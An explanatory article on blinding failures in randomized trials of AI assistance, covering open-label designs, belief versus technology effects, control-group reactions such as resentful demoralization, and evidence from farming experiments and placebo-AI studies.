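# Blinding failures in randomized trials of AI assistance

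## What blinding means in a trial of AI assistance

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of participants the system, set everyone the same task and compare the results. They have run such trials in fields including programming, biology, legal work and customer service. AI developers and governments use the results to judge how useful or dangerous a model is.

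Blinding, or masking, means keeping someone in a trial from knowing who received which condition. A drug trial can often blind patients by giving some of them an inert pill that looks like the real one. In nearly all trials of AI assistance, participants know whether they have the AI. The measured difference between groups therefore reflects both what the AI contributes and how people behave because they know whether they have it.

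### The parts of a trial

In an invented example, 100 people with no training in biology each get a day to write a plan for a laboratory procedure, and experts score the plans out of 100. A computer picks 50 people at random to work with a chatbot and the internet, and the other 50 work with the internet alone. Each group is an *arm* of the trial. The internet-only arm works under the *control condition*, the baseline with which researchers compare the chatbot arm's results. *Uplift* is the change in performance that access to the AI causes, relative to the control condition. If the chatbot arm averages 60 points and the control arm 45, the uplift is 15 points.

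As the glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to differences that existed beforehand, because chance decides who goes into each group. But the intervention has two parts, since people get a chatbot and also know that they got it. Suppose the chatbot's answers raise scores by 10 points, the excitement of having it adds 2, and disappointment lowers the control group's scores by 3. The measured difference would be 15 points, and researchers couldn't tell from the two averages that a third of it came from what people knew.

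*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about 16 studies of AI assistance, six of which were mainly about biology. Fifteen of the studies were randomized trials with an AI arm and a control arm. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because a trial can find that AI has no effect on performance or makes it worse. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that organizations also disagree about the word's meaning. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model.

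An uplift figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the control arm used. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed limit the control arm to internet search or tools without AI, and others give it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a trial of Copilot never compares it with having no tool at all. Internet search also changes over time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that search engines and websites now contain a good deal of AI output, which can reach people who are supposed to be working without it.

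*Contamination* is use of the AI by people whom the trial assigned to go without it. If 10 of the 50 control participants in the example open a chatbot and gain the full 15 points, the control average rises from 45 to 48 and the measured uplift falls to 12. One interviewee expected this kind of cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where control patients probably cannot get the drug. Contamination is distinct from a failure of blinding, which concerns what participants know, but the two are connected because participants who know they lack the AI have a reason to go and find one. A bonus for high scores gives them another reason.

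### Whom a trial can blind

Medicine has the longest experience with blinding. Benjamin Franklin is often credited with the first blinded experiment. He blindfolded people so they couldn't tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique, and showed that it was a sham. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a checklist that medical researchers widely use for reporting randomized trials, recounts this story and lists five groups whose knowledge can bias a result: participants, care providers, data collectors, outcome assessors, and analysts.

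The list carries over to AI trials with small changes. Participants who know their arm may work harder, give up sooner, break the rules or drop out. Staff who hand out tasks and answer questions may encourage one arm more than the other. Graders may mark work up or down because they believe an AI helped to write it. Analysts may choose outcomes or exclusions that favour the result they hoped for. Researchers can divide these roles further, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* identifies up to 11 groups worth considering.

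Because these trials involve so many roles, "double-blind" is a vague term. When researchers surveyed investigators from 200 trials labeled double-blind, they found 18 different combinations of groups who had actually been blind to the assignment. The CONSORT group therefore wants authors to define the term if they use it, and to report whether people in each role were blinded.

How much blinding matters depends on the outcome. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, medical trials that did not use blinding when they could have usually reported exaggerated effects, although some investigations found no such pattern. Blinding the assessors is unlikely to matter when the outcome is objective, such as death from any cause. But the outcome in trials of AI assistance is human performance, which participants' knowledge of their assigned group can affect even when the scoring is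 objective. For example, a computer can mark a multiple-choice test without bias, but the answers still depend on how hard the participants tried.

### Concealing the allocation is a separate matter

Blinding begins once a participant has been assigned to an arm. Before then, a trial needs *allocation concealment*, meaning that whoever enrols participants must not know which arm the next person will join. Suppose the recruiter in the example can see that the next place is in the chatbot arm, and the next applicant is unusually bright. The recruiter can enrol that person now or ask them to come back when the next place is in the other arm. After enough choices like that, the two arms no longer match, and later blinding can't correct the difference.

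A central computer or a set of sealed, opaque envelopes conceals upcoming assignments from the people enrolling participants. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* states that allocation concealment is always possible, even when blinding is not. An *open-label* trial, which tells participants their condition, should therefore still conceal allocation.

Allocation is harder to conceal in an open-label trial, though. Small trials often randomize in blocks to keep the arms equal in size, so two of every four people might get the AI. Staff in an open-label trial see each assignment as it happens. If the first three people in a block of four are assigned to AI, control and AI, staff can work out that the fourth will go to the control arm. The CONSORT guide cites a study of 179 open trials in which small blocks were associated with tampering, and it suggests using large blocks or randomly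 varying their size. AI trials are exposed to this problem. Kelly and colleagues recommend blocked randomization for any trial with fewer than 500 participants, which covers more than half of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. They also recommend that researchers document how they concealed the allocation.

### Three situations that share a name

People use "blinding failure" for three situations that have little in common.

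In an open-label trial, everyone knows their condition by design, so there is no blinding to fail. Asking participants to guess their arm and comparing their answers with chance would show only that they had understood the instructions, since nearly all of them would be right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a typical open-label trial, in which beginners attempted biology problems with and without large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots). The paper warns that participants' expectations could bias the estimates, and explains that nobody could be blinded because "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". It describes the limitation as an absence of "double-blinding", which does not specify who besides the participants knew the assignments.

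*Unblinding* can happen only where researchers tried to hide something. They might give both arms assistants that look identical, or let everyone use an AI without revealing which model it is, and somebody then works out what was hidden. Drug trials can be unblinded by side effects, or by a placebo with slightly the wrong colour or taste. An AI assistant's speed, style or answer quality could have the same effect. In a blinded trial with two equal arms, the rate of correct guesses is informative because people who know nothing should be right about half the time. However, people may also guess from how well they did, which is one reason CONSORT has no checklist item on asking participants to guess their arm.

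The EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, a page from a body that promotes good reporting of health research, cites a random sample of 300 publications on blinded trials, of which only 8% reported on the risk of unblinding. The page also warns against using a fixed code for the groups, because revealing one participant's condition can reveal everyone's. An AI trial that shows all its participants the labels "Model A" and "Model B" runs the same risk, because one participant who recognizes Model A and tells the others can unblind the whole sample.

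Partial blinding, where some people know the arm assignments and others do not, is often a deliberate choice and the best one available. Typically, participants know their arm, while graders see anonymous work in random order. This keeps graders from favoring one arm, but participants' knowledge of their arm can still affect their work. If a participant gives up on a plan early because they are disappointed with their arm, a blinded grader will mark the plan fairly, but the mark will still reflect the lost effort.

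A single trial can involve all three: participants know their arm by design, the researchers try to blind the graders, and some graders recognize the chatbot's prose. It would then be useful to ask the graders to guess which arm the work came from, but not to ask the participants, who already know. "The blinding failed" is therefore too vague to act on.

### Why participants usually know

Paskov and colleagues explain that participants are not blinded because working with an AI is explicit, conversational and central to the task. Unlike a patient who swallows a pill, a participant in an AI trial types questions and reads the answers, perhaps for hours, and those answers are the treatment. If a placebo removed the AI's help, the participant would probably notice. The measured effect may therefore include an *expectancy effect*, caused by what users expect of AI, as well as the effect of what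 the system can do. Whether the expectancy effect counts as a bias or as part of realistic AI use depends on the question the trial is meant to answer.

Paskov and colleagues also rated each methodological problem by how specific it is to language models. The lowest rating is for problems that older trials shared and that standard remedies still largely handle. The highest is for problems with little or no precedent, and only the model changing mid-study received it. Expectancy effects received a middle rating because they have precedent but the standard remedies are inadequate. Two authors rated the problems independently, and a third settled disagreements. They present the ratings as structured judgment, not measurement.

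The middle rating seems right. Surgical trials often cannot blind patients or surgeons either, and a common solution is to have an outsider assess photographs taken before and after treatment. This works well for a lesion, whose appearance doesn't depend on how hard the patient tries. It works less well for a day of problem-solving, because participants' beliefs about the treatment can affect their effort. The practitioners did suggest blinding graders and analysts, but Paskov and colleagues conclude that this does not fully solve the problem. They describe nine solutions to the field's difficulties and list only one, analysis after the trial, as addressing expectancy effects. The techniques they mention under that heading include estimating effects for different kinds of participant, adjusting for people who broke the rules and reweighting for dropout, none of which measures what anyone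 expected.

This evidence comes from a small group of 16 experts, only one of them from an AI company. The researchers had approached 53, partly through one another's recommendations. The interviews can show what people who run these trials find workable, but not that blinding participants is impossible, and the researchers call it only "often infeasible". A trial that compares two models avoids much of the difficulty, because everyone uses an AI and nobody knows which one.

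### What the reporting standards require

CONSORT has two checklist items on blinding, one on who was blinded to the assignment and one on how. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* accepts that blinding is sometimes impossible and sometimes undesirable, since patients in ordinary care know what they are taking, and a trial that aims to resemble ordinary care should let them know. Researchers can always state who knew the assignment, but even in medicine they often don't. In a sample of 622 anaesthesiology trials in leading journals, 14% explicitly stated whether participants, care providers and data collectors were blinded.

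Kelly and colleagues apply the same rule to AI trials in the sixteenth of their 33 guidelines. Researchers should report whether participants, researchers and administrators, outcome assessors, and analysts were blinded. If blinding is impossible because the AI's presence is obvious, they should say so explicitly. The requirements for grading are stricter. Researchers should remove identifying data from the work, shuffle it, and use blinded graders with no other part in the study. They should also check that the graders agree, for instance by requiring an intraclass correlation above 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement.

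A trial can satisfy the participant part of the guideline with one sentence acknowledging that participants knew which arm they were in. Readers then learn that bias is possible, but not how large it might be. They would learn more if researchers also followed two neighbouring guidelines. One is to log effort, such as active and idle time and the number of revisions, because access to AI may itself raise motivation. The other is to give both arms matching interfaces, with a placeholder where the AI would be. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study.

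STREAM goes less far, mainly because McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for reports on benchmark tests, in which a model answers questions without a human user. Their template includes an item on whether the grading was blinded. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift trials in chemistry and biology, covering the choice of control group, contamination, incentives and training in AI use, and refers researchers to CONSORT for the rest. It makes no recommendation on blinding participants. Its closest advice is a warning that training only the AI arm to use the tools may have "saliency or cognitive effects" of its own, which researchers could avoid by training both arms. An AI developer could therefore follow the first version of STREAM fully and still publish an uplift result without reporting what its participants knew.

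## Is knowing you have AI part of its effect?

How much it matters that participants knew their arm depends on the trial's *estimand*, the exact quantity the researchers want to estimate. Some researchers want to know what a model contributes by itself, while others want to know what happens when people get the model and know they have it. Comparing the two arms' averages answers both questions only if participants' beliefs about having the model don't affect their performance, which nobody can assume in advance.

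### Four possible scores

Let Y(z, b) stand for people's average score, where z is what they have and b is what they believe they have. Both take the value 1 for AI and 0 for no AI, so there are four possible averages. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| | Believe they have no AI (b = 0) | Believe they have AI (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Have no AI (z = 0) | 40 | 44 |
| Have AI (z = 1) | 50 | 60 |

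The 44 would come from people who have an ordinary search tool but think it is an AI, and the 50 from people who read the model's answers but think they came from a reference book.

The *open-label effect* is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), or 60 − 40 = 20 points. It splits into these parts:

- The *belief effect* is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), or 44 − 40 = 4 points. People do slightly better because they think they have help.
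- The *technology effect* is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), or 50 − 40 = 10 points. The answers help even people who don't know where they came from.
- The *interaction* is what remains, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0), or 60 − 50 − 44 + 40 = 6 points. People who know they have AI might hand over more of the work or attempt something harder, which pays off only if the AI is really there.

Because of the interaction, the size of the technology effect depends on whether people believe they have AI. Having AI adds 10 points for people who believe they don't have it and 16 points (60 − 44) for people who believe they do. Researchers who report a technology effect therefore need to say which belief they held fixed. The interaction can also be negative, for instance if people stop checking answers once they know an AI wrote them.

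An open-label trial measures only the 40 and the 60, because everyone in it knows whether they have AI. The other two values could be almost anything. If they were 58 and 42 instead of 44 and 50, belief would account for 18 of the 20 points, technology for 2 and the interaction for none, yet the trial's result would be the same. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate of 20 more precise but wouldn't show how it divides among the three. Experiments that mislead people about whether they have AI help can measure the 44, and a few trial designs measure all four values.

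### The case for taking belief out

One side of the dispute treats belief as a confound, an outside influence that researchers could mistake for the effect of the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. The trial should show what the model contributes to people's performance.
2. Part of the open-label difference comes from expecting help, and a convincing fake could produce that part just as well.
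3. The expectation depends on the tool's reputation and on how the researchers introduce it, and both can change while the model stays the same.
4. Researchers should therefore hold belief fixed and report only the technology effect.

This argument is persuasive about the 4 points that belief produces alone, but much less so about the 6 points of interaction, because a convincing fake could not produce those. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction for drugs. It counts the interaction between a drug and patients' behaviour as part of the drug's value, since nobody can get it without the drug, and excludes the effect of behaviour alone. *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) applies the same rule to seeds.

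Under that rule, the AI in the example is worth 10 + 6 = 16 points. The ideal control group would therefore be people who wrongly believe they have AI, because they score 44, which is 16 points below the 60 scored by people who have AI and know it. Comparing people who have AI without knowing it (50) with people who know they don't have it (40) would undervalue the AI.

### The case for leaving belief in

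The opposing argument starts from a different purpose:

1. The trial should forecast what will happen when people get AI.
2. People who use AI outside a trial usually know it.
3. Knowing changes what they attempt, how hard they work and how far they rely on the tool.
4. The consequences of knowing therefore belong to the effect of AI, and the open-label difference is the right estimate.

Medical researchers similarly distinguish *explanatory* trials, which test whether a treatment works under tightly controlled conditions, from *pragmatic* trials, which test what happens when doctors offer it in ordinary care. Blinding suits explanatory trials but can interfere with pragmatic ones. Bulte and colleagues describe a closely related distinction between "efficacy" and "effectiveness" trials, and note that people in effectiveness trials adjust their effort to what they believe.

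Paskov and colleagues don't take a side on whether AI trials should count expectations as part of the effect. They do point out that counting them would make it hard to compare trials that described the AI differently or recruited different kinds of people.

The argument for counting belief as part of AI's effect has a larger gap, though, because its premises cover only people who have AI, while an uplift figure also depends on people who do not. In an open-label trial, control participants know that the study gave AI to others and withheld it from them. An ordinary office worker without AI also knows they have none, but no study has randomly denied it to them. The notation obscures this difference by using b = 0 for both situations. *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects* (Hnilo, 2026) describes the control condition in such a trial as "Not Treated + Awareness of Not Being Treated".

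Social scientists have named two ways that control participants might react to not getting the treatment. In the *John Henry effect*, they work harder to match or beat the treated group, and in *resentful demoralization*, they make less effort because they are disappointed. Suppose the AI group scores 60 and the control group scores 40, so the trial reports an uplift of 20 points. If disappointment lowered the control group's score, and ordinary people without AI would score 43, then giving them AI would raise their scores by only 17 points. If extra effort raised the control group's score, and ordinary people would score 37, the real gain would be 23. Making the AI arm more realistic would not fix either error, because both come from the control group.

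### Three uses of a trial

The right estimand becomes easier to pick once somebody has a decision to make with the result.

When a developer wants to know whether a new model gives more uplift than the last one, participants' beliefs about which model they have are a confound. A blinded comparison of the two models would address this by measuring the difference among people who believe the same thing about what they have. But repeating a trial is expensive, so people will more often be tempted to compare two separate trials. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't rerun an uplift study on another model as they would a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new participants. If one trial found 20 points of uplift and a later one found 24, the extra 4 might come from a better model or from participants having read exciting things about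 it.

An employer deciding whether to buy AI for its staff has more reason to include the effect of belief. The staff will know they have AI, so 60 is roughly the right score for the AI side, provided that their enthusiasm lasts. For the other side, the employer needs the scores of its staff as they work today, not those of volunteers whom a study has turned down. The employer also has to account for extra effort. Bulte and colleagues argue that, to calculate extra benefit from extra output, researchers must subtract the value of any extra inputs. If staff spend two more hours on a report because the new tool makes the job more interesting, the report may well improve, but they could have used those hours for something else.

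Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were at least partly about misuse, such as whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. An attacker who consults a chatbot knows that it is a chatbot, so removing every effect of belief would be a mistake. The interaction may be the main danger, if people who know they have expert help attempt steps they would otherwise have avoided. It is less clear whether to count the pure belief effect. It is part of the risk from AI in general, but a developer deciding whether to release one more model could reasonably leave it out, because would-be attackers can already trust the models they have.

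The control group is the weak point in a misuse trial. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. A paid volunteer who has just learned that they will be working without AI may make less effort, while a determined attacker without AI would keep going. That would exaggerate the uplift from AI. If the control group tried harder instead, the trial would understate the uplift, which is the more dangerous mistake if a developer then releases the model because the measured uplift was small.

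All of this assumes that knowledge of one's assignment affects behaviour enough to matter. Two field experiments in farming have tested that directly.

### Seeds in Tanzania

Bulte and colleagues ran an open trial and a double-blind trial side by side in Mikese, a farming area in central Tanzania, in 2011. They randomly divided 583 households among four groups and gave each household either improved modern cowpea seed or the traditional local variety. In the open trial, farmers knew which seed they had. In the double-blind trial, neither the farmers nor the staff who handed out the seed knew, and the staff told farmers it could be either type. The researchers chose seeds that looked alike and dusted both types with the same purple powder, which protects modern seed in storage. The blinding seems to have worked, since 96% of the farmers in the double-blind trial said they didn't know which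 type they had, and half of the rest guessed wrong.

The average harvests, in kilograms, were as follows:

| | Modern seed | Traditional seed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers knew their seed | 9.87 | 7.24 | 2.63 |
| Farmers did not know | 9.91 | 9.40 | 0.51 |

Modern seed had a clear advantage in the open trial (p = 0.05) and almost none in the blind trial (p = 0.72). Farmers who knew they had traditional seed stood out. They harvested about 2.2 kg less than farmers who had the same seed and didn't know, and they had planted it on smaller plots, averaging 284 square metres against 349 for farmers in the blind trial. Bulte and colleagues conclude that effort explains the entire effect in the open trial.

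Their numbers don't quite support a conclusion that strong. The seed effect was 2.1 kg larger in the open trial than in the blind one, but the reported means and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.0 kg for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it. The comparison between the two groups with traditional seed is better evidence, though still borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.11 on a test less sensitive to extreme harvests). Harvest data are missing for 44% of the households, mostly because they never planted the seed. When the researchers counted households that did not plant or harvest as having harvested nothing, modern seed still showed an advantage only in the open trial, but the difference between the two traditional-seed groups was no longer statistically significant.

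It is also unclear which of those two groups behaved unusually. Perhaps farmers who knew they had traditional seed neglected it after hearing that a better variety existed. Or perhaps they treated it as usual, and farmers in the blind trial took extra care of seed that might have been the better variety. Bulte and colleagues wonder whether taking part in a blind trial felt much like receiving the treatment. In the first case, 7.24 kg is too low a baseline for a forecast. In the second, it is about right, and the open trial gives a fair picture of what would happen if farmers switched to modern seed, at least in the first year. The experiment can't settle this because it had no group of farmers who simply farmed as usual.

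Even the first-year result might not last. Among the farmers who got modern seed, 58% said their harvest was no better than the year before, and Bulte and colleagues expect such farmers to put less into the crop next time. An AI trial that measures people in their first week with a new tool has the same weakness when used to predict later effects.

Recording what people do is only a partial remedy. The researchers had data on labour, soil quality and the use of pesticides or fertilizer, but adjusting for these did not reduce the effort effect at all. Adjusting for plot size, which they had measured in a smaller sample, reduced it only slightly. A standard survey therefore missed most of what the farmers were doing differently. An AI trial that logs active time and numbers of revisions could also miss much of what its participants do differently.

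The blind trial did not fill the missing cells of the Y(z, b) table either, because its farmers thought they might have either seed and their belief therefore lay somewhere between 0 and 1. Bulte and colleagues show that the two trials can still put bounds on the value they are after, technology plus interaction. Suppose that in the AI example a 50% chance of having AI moves people halfway from one belief to the other. In a blind trial, people with AI would then average 55 and people without it 42, a difference of 13. The open trial would find a difference of 20, and technology plus interaction is 16, which lies between the two. The bounds hold only if belief raises effort and effort makes the technology more useful, so they could fail for an AI that makes people careless.

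### Soil tests in India

Hnilo's experiment did include people going about their normal business. It took place in 2025 in 108 villages in Raichur, a district in southern India, and involved 1,667 farmers. The treatment was a soil test with fertilizer advice and a subsidy for farm supplies. In 39 villages, farmers drew balls from a bag in public, and a green ball meant a soil test. In another 39, staff read out the names of winners whom a computer had picked in an office. Slightly over a third of the farmers in these 78 villages got the treatment, and everyone learned who had received it. In 15 more villages every farmer got it, and in the last 15 nobody got it or heard that it existed.

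The experiment therefore varied how farmers learned their assignment, but all of them learned it in both kinds of draw. This is a smaller change than hiding the assignment, so any effect it had is informative.

Two weeks after the soil reports arrived, Hnilo compared treated and control farmers on an index of their farming knowledge and interest in new information. In the computer-draw villages, the two groups scored about the same. In the public-lottery villages, treated farmers scored 0.12 standard deviations below the control group. This gap came from the control farmers, who scored 0.135 standard deviations higher in the lottery villages than in the computer-draw villages, while treated farmers scored almost the same in both. The pattern looks more like a John Henry effect than demoralization, although Hnilo can't identify the mechanism.

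Some control farmers reacted before anyone had received a soil report. In a survey between the draw and the delivery, control farmers in lottery villages already differed from those in computer-draw villages in their farming practices, their handling of money and how far they credited their own effort for their results. Hnilo writes in the abstract that differences in treatment effects "emerge even before the treatment is delivered", but the detailed results support this only for the control group's behaviour. The gap between treated and control farmers did not yet differ reliably between the two kinds of village.

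The statistical evidence is moderate. On the three outcomes closest to farming, the effect of the treatment differed between the two kinds of draw (p = 0.022 after a correction for the small number of village clusters). Across all seven outcomes, the difference was not statistically significant after the same correction (p = 0.21). Many farmers also dropped out, and the main analysis covers 701 of the 1,197 farmers in the lottery and computer-draw villages.

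The villages that never heard of the programme provide the baseline that the Tanzanian experiment lacked. Control farmers in the lottery villages scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than farmers in those villages on the knowledge index and 0.31 higher on risk aversion. Control farmers in the computer-draw villages were closer to the baseline and differed significantly only in how they managed money. Being turned down is only one possible cause of these differences, because control farmers also received their village's average soil results and could talk to neighbours who had their own reports. That information less easily explains the contrast between the lottery and computer-draw villages, since both groups received it.

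Most AI trials probably resemble the computer draw, since participants learn their arm from a screen or an email. On this evidence, their control groups may be less distorted than they would be after a public lottery. Researchers could check by adding a group that does the same tasks without hearing that the study involves AI. If that group scored 43 and the open-label control group scored 40, knowing they had been left out would have lowered the control group's score by 3 points.

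Hnilo recommends including participants' awareness in the estimand and documenting it so that others can compare studies. An open-label AI trial would then report the effect it measures, which is the effect of having AI and knowing it, compared with not having it and knowing that the study withheld it.

### Varying the odds of treatment

Chassang and colleagues propose a way to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of believing you have it, without deceiving participants. Researchers randomly assign participants to a high or a low chance of treatment and tell them which chance they have. They then run an ordinary blind trial within each group, using a second random draw to decide who gets the treatment. People who think they are probably getting the treatment should behave more like people who know they are, so the stated chance changes belief separately from the treatment itself.

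Applied to the AI example, one group might hear that its chance of having the real AI is 20%, and the other that it is 80%. If belief moves people in proportion to the odds, the averages would be:

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance | 40.8 | 52.0 | 11.2 |
| 80% chance | 43.2 | 58.0 | 14.8 |

Having AI has an effect of 11.2 points at low odds and 14.8 at high odds. Raising the odds among people without AI has an effect of 43.2 − 40.8 = 2.4 points, and the interaction is 14.8 − 11.2 = 3.6. The last two figures are smaller than the full belief effect of 4 and the full interaction of 6 because the odds moved by only 60 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 recovers the full values if belief works in proportion to the odds. The signs of the effects don't depend on that assumption, and they may be enough for researchers to tell whether belief matters.

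The same reasoning shows how an ordinary blind trial can mislead. Chassang and colleagues imagine an antidepressant that works by easing social anxiety, so it helps only patients who go out and meet people. Patients with a 50% chance of getting the drug might not bother to go out, and the drug would appear to do nothing. If the chance were 75%, more would go out and the drug would appear to work. An AI that mainly helps people who attempt ambitious work could fail a blind trial in the same way.

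Nobody had run such a trial when they wrote, so Chassang and colleagues looked for the pattern in six existing antidepressant trials in which the chance of treatment ranged from 50% to 70%. Patients dropped out less often when their chance of treatment was higher. For paroxetine, they found an interaction between drug and behaviour of 3.4 points on a 40-point depression scale, but no effect of either alone. For imipramine, they found separate effects of the drug and of behaviour, but no interaction. They call this evidence only suggestive, and it is weak even by that standard, because the paroxetine result compares a single trial at 50% with two at higher odds. Anything else unusual about that single trial would look like an effect of belief.

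*Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) proposes letting participants give something up to influence their chance of treatment, which reveals how much they expect from the treatment. Bulte and colleagues warned that this approach needs large samples.

Varying participants' odds of having AI works only while they are unsure whether they have it, and people usually notice. The method therefore suits trials in which participants are unsure which assistant they have, for example with a 20% or 80% chance of having the newest model. Sample size is also an obstacle. With the averages above, detecting the 3.6-point interaction as reliably as the 13-point average technology effect would take about 50 times as many participants.

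## How belief about AI help changes performance

Participants' knowledge of their arm can affect their results only by changing what they do, such as how long they persist, which tools they open or whether they finish the study. This can happen in at least eight ways. The table shows how each would change the measured uplift of an AI that does help, compared with a trial in which people worked as they normally would.

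| Route | What happens | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | People with AI try harder because they expect to succeed, or ease off because they expect the AI to do the work | Rises or falls |
| Novelty | A new tool holds people's interest for a while, or they spend time playing with it | Rises or falls |
| Pleasing the experimenter | People try to produce the result they think the researchers want | Rises if they think the researchers want AI to succeed |
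| Overuse | People use AI for steps they would do better alone, because the study is about AI | Usually falls |
| John Henry effect | Control participants work harder to keep up | Falls |
| Resentful demoralization | Disappointed control participants make less effort | Rises |
| Unequal dropout | Different kinds of people leave the two arms | Rises or falls |
| Contamination | Control participants use AI anyway | Falls |

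Experimenters have studied expectancy more than any other route. *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging*, a review of ways to help older people's memory, explains that expectations can change people's confidence, motivation, goals, persistence and effort, which in turn affect how well they do on mental tasks. But high expectations can also lower the AI arm's score if people stop checking the AI's answers.

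Overuse is plausible because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. In an experiment on simple tasks reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted an average time of 43 seconds with AI, but the actual average was 86. They predicted 99 seconds for working alone, close to the actual 94. Overall, AI did not significantly reduce completion time. Participants who send every small step to the AI because they think that is the purpose of the study would therefore gain little on tasks like these. On tasks that AI does well, however, overuse could raise measured uplift above what people would get in ordinary work, where they might forget to use it.

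Dropout can change the measured uplift as much as effort can. In the invented trial with 50 people in each arm, the chatbot arm averaged 60 and the control arm 45. Suppose the ten weakest control participants, who would have averaged 25, get discouraged and leave. The other 40 average 50, so the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 10. If instead the ten strongest, who would have averaged 65, leave because they don't think working without AI is worth their time, the remaining control participants average 40 and the uplift rises to 20.

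Several of these errors can occur in the same trial and cancel out. If disappointment lowers the control group's average by 3 points and secret chatbot use raises it by 3, the trial's estimate is right by luck. An open-label estimate can therefore be too high or too low. Readers can't treat it as an upper limit on the true uplift, as they might if enthusiasm for AI were the only problem, or as a lower limit. They need evidence about which errors affected that trial and by how much.

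### Sham AI before 2025

Researchers in human-computer interaction have used placebos to test how expecting AI help affects performance. They tell people that an AI is helping them when no AI is running, and compare their performance with that of people who expect no help.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments. In the first, people unscrambled 20 words, with 45 seconds for each. The researchers told one group that the difficulty would adapt to their mistakes, and another that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through a webcam and choose puzzles to suit them. They told a control group that it would get no assistance. In fact, everyone got the same puzzles in random order. The researchers recruited 369 people but analysed only 255, mainly because many failed questions about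 the instructions.

Control participants solved 70.6% of the puzzles, compared with 71.1% in the group that expected the AI to adapt to their mistakes and 67.6% in the webcam group. Neither group's difference from the control group was statistically significant. As in an open-label trial, the control participants knew they were missing out, because they had read about both kinds of assistance before learning that they would get neither. Any rivalry or disappointment they felt could therefore have affected their scores, though few people are likely to feel strongly about not getting help with a 15-minute word game.

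In the second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in random order. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. On average, participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. They solved about 24.5 with it and 24.3 without it. Afterwards, they still rated their performance as better with the AI.

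Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to show a larger gain (r = 0.28), and took this as partial support for the idea that expectations affect performance. However, they had not assigned individual expectations at random, so some other difference between people could explain the correlation.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, used a task that depends more on attention. In each of 400 trials, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it had been. For half of the trials, they read on the screen that an AI was active and adjusting the pace to their stress, supposedly measured by electrodes on their fingers. For the other half, they read that the AI was inactive. The pace was random throughout.

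Participants answered in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought the AI was on and 611 when they thought it was off, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly more accurate, at 90.1% against 89.4%. To find out how people could get faster without making more mistakes, the researchers fitted a *drift-diffusion model*. It treats a decision as the gathering of noisy evidence until there is enough for one of two answers. People can answer sooner in three ways:

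- They can gather evidence faster, which the model calls a higher drift rate.
- They can settle for less evidence, which also leads to more mistakes.
- They can spend less time on everything else, such as moving a finger to the key.

In the fitted model, people who thought the AI was on gathered evidence faster and wanted slightly more of it before they answered. They seem to have concentrated better and been a little more careful. They also spent less time on steps other than gathering evidence, especially if they had read a negative description of the AI. Kloft and colleagues suggest that people may have gathered evidence faster because they felt more confident.

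This result warrants caution. The gain was small, and practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the experiment. The researchers' regression estimated the AI effect at about 8 milliseconds, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12. But it accounted only for differences in people's overall speed, and assumed that the AI label changed everyone's speed by the same amount. If each of the 58 people in this analysis counts as a single observation, the published effect size implies a much wider interval, from 8 milliseconds slower to 22 faster.

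It is also unclear whether belief caused the gain. Only 27 of 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect was similar regardless of what they said they had believed. Kloft and colleagues see this as a sign that the effect is robust, but if belief caused the effect, it should be weaker in people who didn't believe. It may not have appeared weaker because the researchers asked about belief after revealing the deception, when some participants may have preferred to say they had seen through it.

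The experiment also varied what people read about the AI. Some participants read that it was cutting-edge and had improved performance, while others read that it was unreliable and had made earlier users slower and more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with it. Kloft and colleagues argue that people who read the negative description had no reason to think the researchers wanted them to improve, so a wish to please can't explain the gain. The argument is reasonable, but participants could still have guessed that researchers studying an AI system were looking for a benefit.

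In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description. Those who had to prove they understood it still expected to be faster with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right. Some of the optimism in the original experiment may therefore have come from people who skimmed the text.

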